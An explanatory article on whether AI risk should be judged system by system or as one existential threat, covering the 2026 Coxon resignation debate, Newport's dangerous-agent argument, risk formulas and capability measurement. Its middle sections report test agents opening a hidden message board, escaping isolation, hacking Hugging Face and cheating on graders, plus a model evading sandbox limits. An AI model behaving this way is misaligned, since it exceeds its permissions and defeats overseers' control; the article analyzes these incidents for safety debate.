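# Judging AI systems one by one or treating AI as a single existential threat

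## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer programs that do things that would otherwise require human intelligence, from playing chess to writing software. People who study its dangers disagree about what to assess. Some favor case-by-case assessment, in which they judge the danger of each AI system, or each use of it, from its own capabilities, permissions and setting. Others favor the aggregate framing, in which they treat AI development as a whole as one source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. An argument between the two sides reached a mass audience in September 2026.

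On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. On X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

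Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He personally estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but fears later systems that could improve themselves.

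The computer scientist Cal Newport objected the next day, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), that the warning concerned one hazardous kind of system and not AI in general. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views and that a top Pentagon official had dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, sided with Coxon. He sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

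### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in a 2002 paper, for threats that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An asteroid big enough to end human life would qualify under either definition, but the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people, would not, because Europe recovered.

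Both definitions cover not only extinction but also a future in which people survive and can never regain control of their own affairs. In the September posts, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *The potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could be similarly bad. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, the answer is permanent disempowerment. Still, Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone and Christiano's warning is about losing control, so an estimate of one cannot be used as an estimate of the other. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert complains in his newsletter, Interconnects, that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but disasters such as cyberattacks on critical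 infrastructure likely enough to debate.

A model is the trained program before anyone connects it to tools, users or data. For example, a model is the file of numbers that a hobbyist downloads to run a chatbot on a laptop. Many of the best-known models are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to predict and produce language. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools, permissions and safeguards around it. ChatGPT is a system because OpenAI supplies an app, web search and usage rules along with the model. One model can be used in many systems, so judging the model and judging the system may give different answers.

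An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. Newport describes the usual design as a loop in which an ordinary program sends an LLM the goal and the current state, prompts it for the next action, carries out that action, records the result and repeats. One example is a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and keeps trying until they pass.

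A narrow system does one task or works in one field, like the chess program on a phone. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks without being rebuilt. The same chatbot, for example, can draft a letter to a landlord and explain a tax form. Superintelligence is Bostrom's word for a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field that matters. Nobody has built one, but an example would be a single program that outdoes the best chemists at chemistry, the best generals at planning a war, and the best people in most other lines of work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it is superhuman only at chess.

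### From Bostrom's book to "AI as Normal Technology"

Bostrom gave the extinction argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine's intelligence places little limit on what its goals might be, and that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. If such a machine became far more capable than people and its goals were even slightly wrong, people might get no second chance to correct them. Bostrom wrote before LLMs became the basis of general-purpose AI, and he reasoned from goals and intelligence in general, not from the record of any particular product. Supporters think this makes the argument broadly applicable, while critics object that it lacks evidence.

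Nine years later, much of the field backed the worry. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that urged the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it to one sentence to get broad agreement, but this meant the signatories did not have to agree on which systems pose the danger, how it would come about or what anyone should do. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, answered that scientists should work on AI's known harms and stop distracting people with speculative ones. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had already said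 that societies can manage several risks at once.

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a full alternative, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they do not mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They make three claims with the phrase:

- As a description, it means that present-day AI is a tool. Thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society.
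- As a prediction, it means that AI will transform economies over decades. Researchers must first invent methods, companies must then turn these into products, and people and firms must take the products up, and there are speed limits at each stage.
- As a prescription, it means that people can and should keep control of AI without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Governments should reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and recover from them.

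Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Someone could accept one of the three claims without the others, for example by agreeing with the description of the AI of 2025 but doubting the prediction. Rapid gains in ability don't settle the prediction, because it concerns how fast societies put AI to use. Those gains have been large. Interconnects, which is skeptical of the extinction argument, now describes models as superhuman in mathematics and software engineering. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe only what they regard as the median outcome and give no probabilities, so a person could agree with them about the median and still believe in a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

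In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts Coxon's warning as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over AI safety since 2023, starting with Hinton's departure from Google.

### The two positions at full strength

Supporters of the aggregate framing start from the leading companies' goal, which *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) describes as AI better than the best humans at almost all relevant tasks. Companies including Anthropic and Meta plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars or more on reaching it. Supporters also argue that nobody can yet make such a system reliably pursue the intended aims. Marks, quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026), says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Finally,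 supporters argue that each company keeps building partly because it fears a less responsible one will get there first. If all this holds, the danger lies mainly in systems that do not exist yet and in the race to build them. Even if every product on the market today passed inspection, that would reveal little about either, and banning one product would not stop the race.

Critics mostly attack the assumption that the companies will succeed. Much of the dispute depends on recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs a better one. Lambert, in Interconnects, agrees that AI now speeds up AI research, but argues that human bottlenecks in building models and allocating resources will hold it back. He expects AI to surpass people in more fields but remain weak in intuition and creativity.

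Judging AI systems one by one resembles the way regulators treat other technologies, since they license individual drugs and pesticides rather than chemistry as a whole. An LLM that helps an accountant with a spreadsheet may do real damage once somebody gives it hacking tools and leaves it unsupervised for days. Its owners can change each of those conditions, but they can't work out which one to change from an overall probability of doom from AI. People who hold this position can still believe that AI is harmful. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks, and that constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. The position does assume that someone can recognise a dangerous system in time, and that many systems together are not far more dangerous than separate inspections would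 show.

The two sides can draw opposite lessons from the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during a test in a supposedly isolated environment, had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marks cites such break-outs, by models from several developers, as a sign that developers cannot reliably control what they make, and stresses that nobody asked the models to do it. Newport blames OpenAI, which he says added dangerous features to a common technology, removed restrictions and contained the experiment poorly. Both could be right, because careless conditions can explain how a model got out without explaining why it tried to.

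### Three questions that people run together

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The classification question is whether AI is a single thing and, if so, whether it is more like a tool or a new kind of actor. The estimation question is whether to estimate the danger for each system, for each type of accident or for the whole course of development. The question about rules is whether they should apply to a product, a use, a company or the training of stronger models. The positions of four participants show that an answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Coxon's entry on rules comes from CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, and Newport's from a follow-up essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026).

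| | What AI is | Where to look for the danger | What rules should attach to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | A technology on its way to self-improving superintelligence | The race as a whole | Development itself, perhaps with a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities |
| Newport | Many technologies, of which LLMs are one | Reckless experiments with certain agents | The few companies chasing superintelligence |
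| Narayanan and Kapoor | One general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity | Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, each analysed separately | Society's resilience, with no drastic limits on AI |
| Interconnects | Uneven tools, superhuman at some tasks and poor at others | Each kind of disaster separately | Each risk in its own way, with more openness from the companies and penalties for crimes |

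Narayanan and Kapoor speak of AI in the singular as readily as Coxon does, but they recommend nearly the opposite policy. Newport insists that AI is many things, yet he wants intervention against a handful of companies rather than product-by-product inspection, arguing that slowing those companies down would leave most other AI research untouched.

Someone can also accept the existential risk and still want every system tested. Anthropic employs Hubinger and Marks, and it publishes assessments of how dangerous its AI is. Maxwell reports that in its August 2026 safety report, Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophe from highly capable AI conducting research on its own, though with less confidence than before. Hubinger's two judgements are similarly compatible, because his low rating is for existing models and his 10% is for whatever the industry may have built by 2036.

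## Whether "AI" names one hazard or many

In his essays of 9 and 10 September 2026, Newport argued that Hubinger was really warning about one kind of program, an LLM-powered agent that a company has set up in an unusually risky way. He concluded that companies could stop setting agents up that way and the rest of AI could continue. His argument starts from the loop that drives an agent, in which an ordinary program repeatedly prompts an LLM for the next action and carries out whatever action the LLM outputs.

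Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix a bug. The LLM might first suggest opening a file. The program opens it and puts the contents into the next prompt, the LLM suggests changing a line, and the loop continues until the bug is gone. The prompt gets longer with each pass, and eventually the clutter makes the suggestions worse. Newport (2026) explains the usual remedy in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* The main loop delegates a single step to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt, does that step and sends back the result. The second loop can also start others. In Newport's view, an "agent swarm" is just this way of keeping prompts short.

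Millions of software developers use such agents every day, and Newport does not consider those dangerous. He worries about agents that have four further properties:

- They have tools and information for computer hacking.
- Their developers have removed the LLM's guardrails, so it no longer refuses requests about dangerous or illegal acts.
- They have few or no checks on their actions. An ordinary coding agent, by contrast, has a long list of commands that it will not run even if the LLM suggests them.
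- They run for long periods, sometimes several days, without human supervision, and their programmers have set them never to give up.

With that class defined, his argument runs as follows:

1. When Hubinger and his colleagues warn that AI could kill everyone, they most likely have this class of agent in mind.
2. LLM-powered agents outside the class make mistakes but do nothing alarming.
3. The class is narrow, and companies choose to build it.
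4. Anthropic and OpenAI could stop with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue."
5. Many of the most impressive AI systems, such as those that play games, study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with LLMs and would be unaffected.
6. Therefore the companies should leave this class unbuilt, and nobody needs to fear or restrain AI in general.

Newport also doubts that LLM-powered agents can become superintelligent, and so expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk." The argument above does not depend on that claim, since someone who thought such agents could end the world would have even more reason to oppose building them.

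### The Hugging Face incident

Newport's main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began two months earlier, while the company was training new research models. OpenAI intended many of the agents in that training to work alone and offline. On 12 May one of them left a note in a shared software service asking for a missing file, and agents then used the service as a message board. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet through it.

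A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board. They then restarted the hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

Agents that were stuck on their exercises now looked for solutions elsewhere. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face's servers by combining login credentials found on the open internet with previously unknown security flaws. They ran their own code there and obtained some private data. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but kept going because they had read that the grader also checks how an agent found it. OpenAI's version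 of the grader did no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents declined to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical."

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion into the company's systems. The company did not yet know whose agent system it was or which model powered it. Its AI-based monitoring had detected the intrusion, and its staff then used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

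In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters its products use to block risky hacking work, in order to measure the most the models could do. This setup closely matches Newport's dangerous class. OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This finding is the strongest support for Newport from the incident, because the model itself was unchanged.

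Newport also denies that the agents' behavior revealed any hidden will. In an essay on 27 July, Newport called the break-in a "quirky (but rational)" plan of the sort LLMs often produce, and pointed out that ExploitGym's creators had often seen agents succeed through a different flaw from the one supplied. Archer (2026) goes further in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a joint essay with Nobel Suhendra, arguing that a generally intelligent agent would question a task that had become absurd, whereas an LLM extends whatever story its prompt has started. Archer therefore sees the incident as showing the limits of AI's generality. Even if Archer is right about minds, Hugging Face still had to rebuild its machines, and an agent could be dangerous precisely because it cannot tell when to stop.

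Supporters of the aggregate framing see the same facts as an early case of misalignment. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander grants that OpenAI had switched off some guardrails, that it may have botched the test environment and that AIs have cheated on benchmarks for years. He still thinks that people who deny that a misaligned AI went rogue are missing the point. OpenAI's investigation partly supports him. It found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. So the tendency was already forming in training before the July tests. OpenAI thinks the messaging spread from other training in which it had deliberately let agents cooperate.

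These findings also count against Newport's account of swarms. He describes a main loop that deliberately starts other loops, but the agents on the message board had separate tasks and OpenAI had not connected them. His point about the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI quoted at length, is stronger. Studies have found that such text can be plausible but unrelated to how the model reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction tend to write like it. But the agents did post the messages and carry out the break-in, and Hugging Face recorded the break-in independently.

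### Whether the dangerous class stands apart

Newport's reading of Hubinger is doubtful. Hubinger fears later systems that could improve themselves, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on existing models. The two kinds of system may overlap, since Newport mentions reports that companies are letting agents update parts of their own code. Still, a company could give up such agents and keep training the stronger models that worry Hubinger.

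Newport argues that ordinary coding agents are safe, reporting that OpenAI scanned "tens of millions" of records of their exchanges with LLMs and found no high-severity incidents. As he describes it, this result comes from a company checking its own agents and leaves out less severe incidents, which do happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work alone for very long periods and had not been set up for hacking. In one test, it was told to post its results only in an internal chat, but it spent an hour getting round the limits of its isolated environment so that it could post them on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they reached those limits. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole sessions and reported no serious evasion in the weeks after it restored access. The harm was slight,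 which is consistent with Newport's argument, but the agent overstepped its limits without having most of the properties on his list.

A bigger difficulty is that the dangerous class is a configuration, not a separate technology. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, is also the model behind OpenAI's products. With its refusals reduced, it repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied some private data into a public dataset. Once a model exists, whoever controls it can add tools and remove checks. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone who downloads them can do the same. Newport could answer that a configuration is easier to give up than a technology, because the company keeps the model and changes only how it runs it, but that assumes the company wants to comply.

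Benthall largely agrees with Newport but asks, "How long a horizon? How dangerously equipped?" All four properties come in degrees. An agent might work unsupervised for ten minutes or ten days, and a tool that finds security flaws helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them. OpenAI's evidence suggests that risk rises gradually, without a sharp threshold. The agents that spent the most effort on reasoning drove the incident, and some turned to riskier strategies as they spent more. Regulators could still pick a cutoff, as they do with speed limits, but they would need measurements to justify it, which Newport doesn't provide.

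Missing guardrails don't reliably show that a model is dangerous either. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, the guardrails blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Like the attackers, the staff needed a model that would process attack code, so they switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on their own machines.

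Newport gives no figures for his claim that stopping would cost the companies almost nothing. Much of an agent's usefulness comes from long unsupervised runs, since a customer who hands over a day's work does not want to approve every step. OpenAI says that the same persistence that leads to unwanted actions also lets a model take on difficult, open-ended problems, and the long-running model described above had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Newport's claim is more plausible if it covers only agents with all four properties. Few customers need an unsupervised hacking agent with no guardrails, though security teams might want something close to one. OpenAI lets approved defenders, now including Hugging Face, use its models for such work.

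Developers also argue that they have to test these configurations. OpenAI runs hacking tests with reduced safeguards to decide what protections a product needs, and it expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable ability soon. A reader commenting under Newport's second essay spelled out the argument that competitors, criminals or governments will use this configuration even if the companies ignore it. The problem is not confined to one company. Newport reports in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that Anthropic's hacking system also gained unauthorized access to real systems, and Torr, an outside researcher, told Scientific American that such surprises will become more common.

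This is a good reason to test, but it does not excuse the way OpenAI tested in July. A company can remove a model's refusals and still watch what the model does. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The developers' reply is therefore a weaker answer to Newport's demand for ordinary laboratory caution than to his demand that they not build the whole class of systems.

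He is also right that slowing two LLM companies would not stop work on proteins or self-driving cars. But other kinds of AI may still be dangerous. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers easily repurposed a system for designing medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. That system was not a long-running agent and needed no hacking tools. A critic could reply that a list of molecules harms nobody until someone makes the poison, so the real hazard is the weapon.

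### The virus and the warhead

Benthall makes a version of that reply. He starts from a formula that researchers also use for natural disasters, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability:

R = H × E × V

H is the probability of the harmful event, E is the value of what it could damage, and V can be read as the share of that value it would destroy. Suppose a town has a 1% chance of flooding in a given year, its houses are worth $10 million, and a flood would destroy 30% of their value. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 million × 0.3, or $30,000 a year. For extinction, the exposure (E) is every human life from the catastrophe until the sun burns out.

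Benthall then asks what the hazard is. In one popular scenario, somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone, and in another, a swarm of AI agents sets off nuclear weapons. The virus or the warheads would do the killing, while AI would make the event easier or more likely. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question about viruses, and Benthall doubts that people who work on AI have answered it. He adds that if such a virus is possible, people might well design it eventually without AI, in which case AI would only make it happen sooner. Anyone who takes the danger seriously should therefore want stronger public health institutions and liability rules that deter people from making such viruses by any means, including AI agents.

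AI still matters in his formula, because anything that makes a lethal virus easier to design raises H. Swoboda and colleagues describe how small groups or even individuals might build a weapon, since LLMs can pass expert knowledge about pathogens to people who lack it and the cost of making genes to order keeps falling. How much this matters depends on how far AI brings the date forward, which Benthall leaves open. If AI brings it forward by a few months, it hardly changes the risk. If it does so by fifty years, people lose time in which they could have improved vaccines and outbreak monitoring, and AI accounts for most of the risk in that period.

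Experts on viruses or war could narrow the range, but they have no past human extinction to study. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that any cause would have to be historically very improbable or entirely unprecedented, which leaves deep uncertainty.

Benthall recognizes that one scenario is different, in which an AI dominates humanity for its own survival. There, the AI itself is the hazard. Hinton had described this scenario to the BBC on the day Benthall wrote, saying that people who want to know what life is like when you are not "the apex intelligence" should ask a chicken. Benthall responds by considering how vulnerable people are. He says that they are varied and resilient, and that agents depend on energy and components that people could sabotage, and on somebody paying to run them. He would like researchers to study how groups have dominated one another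 in the past, with and without technical advantages. These questions are sensible but still unanswered, and they are the ones that matter most for the September warnings. Hubinger was worried about aligning a superintelligence and Christiano about losing control, and better defenses against viruses would do little about either.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides the danger by type of risk rather than by product. The six types are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Chin compares them on seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and traces how each could lead to harm. Someone using this list could accept Benthall's argument as applied to weapons of mass destruction but reject it for both kinds of loss of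 control.

### Human frailty

Newport calls OpenAI's conduct in July negligent. If negligence is the problem, more careful people might be the whole solution. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the general form of this idea, which they found in press interviews and opinion pieces, as the argument from human frailty. By frailties they mean ordinary human limitations, including poor foresight, bias, forgetfulness and recklessness, and the similar failings of organizations. These can affect how people design a system, how they use it and how they regulate it. The argument has five steps and a conclusion:

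1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the existential risk from AI in this way.
4. People have other good reasons to spend resources on reducing those frailties.
5. If people can reduce the risk in this way and already have reason to do so, there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or an AI takeover.
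6. Therefore there is little need to spend much on studying them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the opening claim. AI research is spread across the world, so several groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their results. A defender can reply that combining results without enough care is itself a frailty. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this reply has merit, but warn that if every accident counts as human frailty once an investigator traces it back far enough, the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance about AI.

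Swoboda and colleagues also reject the claim that takeover scenarios need little study because human frailty matters. People can work on both, and they may have to study the scenarios to learn which frailties are dangerous. If superintelligent AI does threaten humanity, there may be only one chance to respond correctly, whereas societies learned to make most other technologies safe over repeated attempts. Some frailties may also be incurable. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, assess the danger so differently that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which gives little reason to trust human judgment to catch every mistake. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but that the case against studying the extreme scenarios fails.

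The July incident fits that verdict. Human failings played a large part, since one team's observations in May did not reach the people who needed them in July. OpenAI has responded with clearer rules on who must escalate a warning and who can stop a test, but it is also changing how it trains its models. It now rewards them for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. OpenAI chose those changes after studying in detail how its agents had escaped and cooperated, the kind of research that is largely unnecessary according to the argument from human frailty.

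## Narrow and general capability

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on general-purpose models, whereas the drug-design program that proposed chemical weapons in 2022 could only design molecules. Both were dangerous, so a system does not need broad abilities to cause harm. But most arguments about extinction concern a system that is good at nearly everything.

A capability profile records a system's level in each field separately. The table shows part of the profile of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2026. The tax score comes from *DAYJOB*, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) made by Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers. The other scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

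| Field | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% |
| Exploiting software flaws | ExploitBench | 100% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% |
| Professional tax work | DAYJOB: Tax | 4.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the tax benchmark passes an attempt only if it scores at least 95% on the grading scheme. The best model on it, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. Still, a good accountant would have nearly the opposite profile.

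The rival view places every mind on one scale that runs from narrow AI through artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes rely on it. Predicting that intelligence will grow exponentially requires a quantity that grows, and there is no such quantity unless minds can be ranked.

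### The case against one scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are many of each, and they argue that any way of weighting them to get one number would be arbitrary.

Suppose a model scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 2 in tax work, while an accountant scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, both average 5.5. The model leads by 6.9 to 5.3 if mathematics makes up 70% of the total, but trails by 4.1 to 5.7 if it makes up 30%. The right weights can't be worked out from the scores.

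Measuring AI against human ability does not solve this. People once treated mastery of chess as a high point of intellect, then stopped when machines achieved it. Humans also have weaknesses, such as a very small working memory. IQ tests don't help much either. LLMs can already score above the human average on them, but a high score need not indicate wider abilities in a machine, even if it does in people.

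Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some fields, subhuman in others, and prone to errors that few people would make. An image classifier that handles a huge range of pictures may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence, so critics should not take the classifier's mistake as proof that it understands nothing. Likewise, one brilliant result does not show that a system is good at anything else. These points count against both dismissing LLMs because they miscount letters and expecting a takeover because they win mathematics prizes.

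The philosopher Susan Schneider had already made a related argument in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She calls today's chatbots "savant systems" because they can draw on much of the internet in seconds but also invent facts and flatter their users. She argues that AI could become superintelligent without passing through a humanlike stage, since no developer would remove a superhuman skill to make a model resemble a normal person. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning may therefore never see it. Schneider also agrees that humanity might have only one chance to control a superintelligence, so it is possible to reject the single scale and still accept the extinction argument.

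Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the scale, mainly because they think it measures the wrong thing. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but only modern people can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this difference to knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another tool.

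Narayanan and Kapoor then divide the path to disaster into two steps. Growing capabilities might give AI systems more and more power, and that power might lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can do. People who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about that, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right aims.

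Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. That comparison assumes the AI acts in those people's interests. OpenAI's staff had excellent AI in July 2026, but their own agents still broke into another company. The comparison also fails in chess, where, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

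### Can a machine be larger than a human?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to improve itself until it far exceeds people. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, borrows a parody from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. The parody uses the usual objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human:

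- Size has no clear definition. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another.
- Each single measure gives odd results. If size means weight, a hot-air balloon might have a negative size.
- People can use machines to become larger. A person standing on a train is, in a sense, larger than the train or the person alone.

A jumbo jet is obviously larger than a human, and the AI Futures Project says that some minds are just as obviously smarter than others. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about either without knowing that.

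The parody succeeds because a jumbo jet exceeds a person in length, height, mass and volume, so every sensible way of combining those measures gives the same answer. In symbols, let *a*₁ to *a*ₙ be one system's levels in *n* fields and *b*₁ to *b*ₙ another's. If every *a* is greater than the matching *b*, then for any positive weights *w*:

*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ > *w*₁*b*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

If the model in the earlier example scored 7 on tax instead of 2, it would beat the accountant in both fields and rank higher whatever the weights. Superintelligence as Bostrom defined it comes close to meeting this condition, so the lack of a single scale does not make the idea incoherent.

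This does not mean that anyone will build such a system. GPT-6 Astra still resembles the snake more than the jet. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI work differently, while the AI Futures Project expects AI to get so far ahead that the remaining exceptions stop mattering. Definitions can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what companies will manage to build.

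### Do abilities rise together?

It matters here whether a model that improves in one field also tends to improve in others. Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and nearly as high, 0.68, for those in different categories.

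Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cautions that models built years apart differ on almost any task. Height and vocabulary would likewise correlate strongly in a group of five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounts for about half of the variation, and all of its weights are positive, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A second, much weaker pattern separates models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models dominate the agent end, which explains the title.

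Abilities might rise together because they depend on one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. Or they might be unrelated, and rise together because customers want them all and developers improve them at the same time. Epoch AI calls the first possibility "deep" and the second "contingent". It treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's hard work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

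The answer affects how governments could control dangerous skills. If the deep explanation is right, a company that trains a model to write better software will also make it better at biology, even unintentionally. Under the contingent explanation, a model becomes good at designing pathogens mostly because somebody paid for that ability, and a developer could choose not to. Even then, some skills, such as repairing and exploiting software flaws, would be hard to separate. Epoch AI expects general improvement to continue under either explanation, but under the contingent one only while companies can afford each gain.

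### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this shared ranking to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

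score(*m*, *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer estimates all three together from the models' actual scores.
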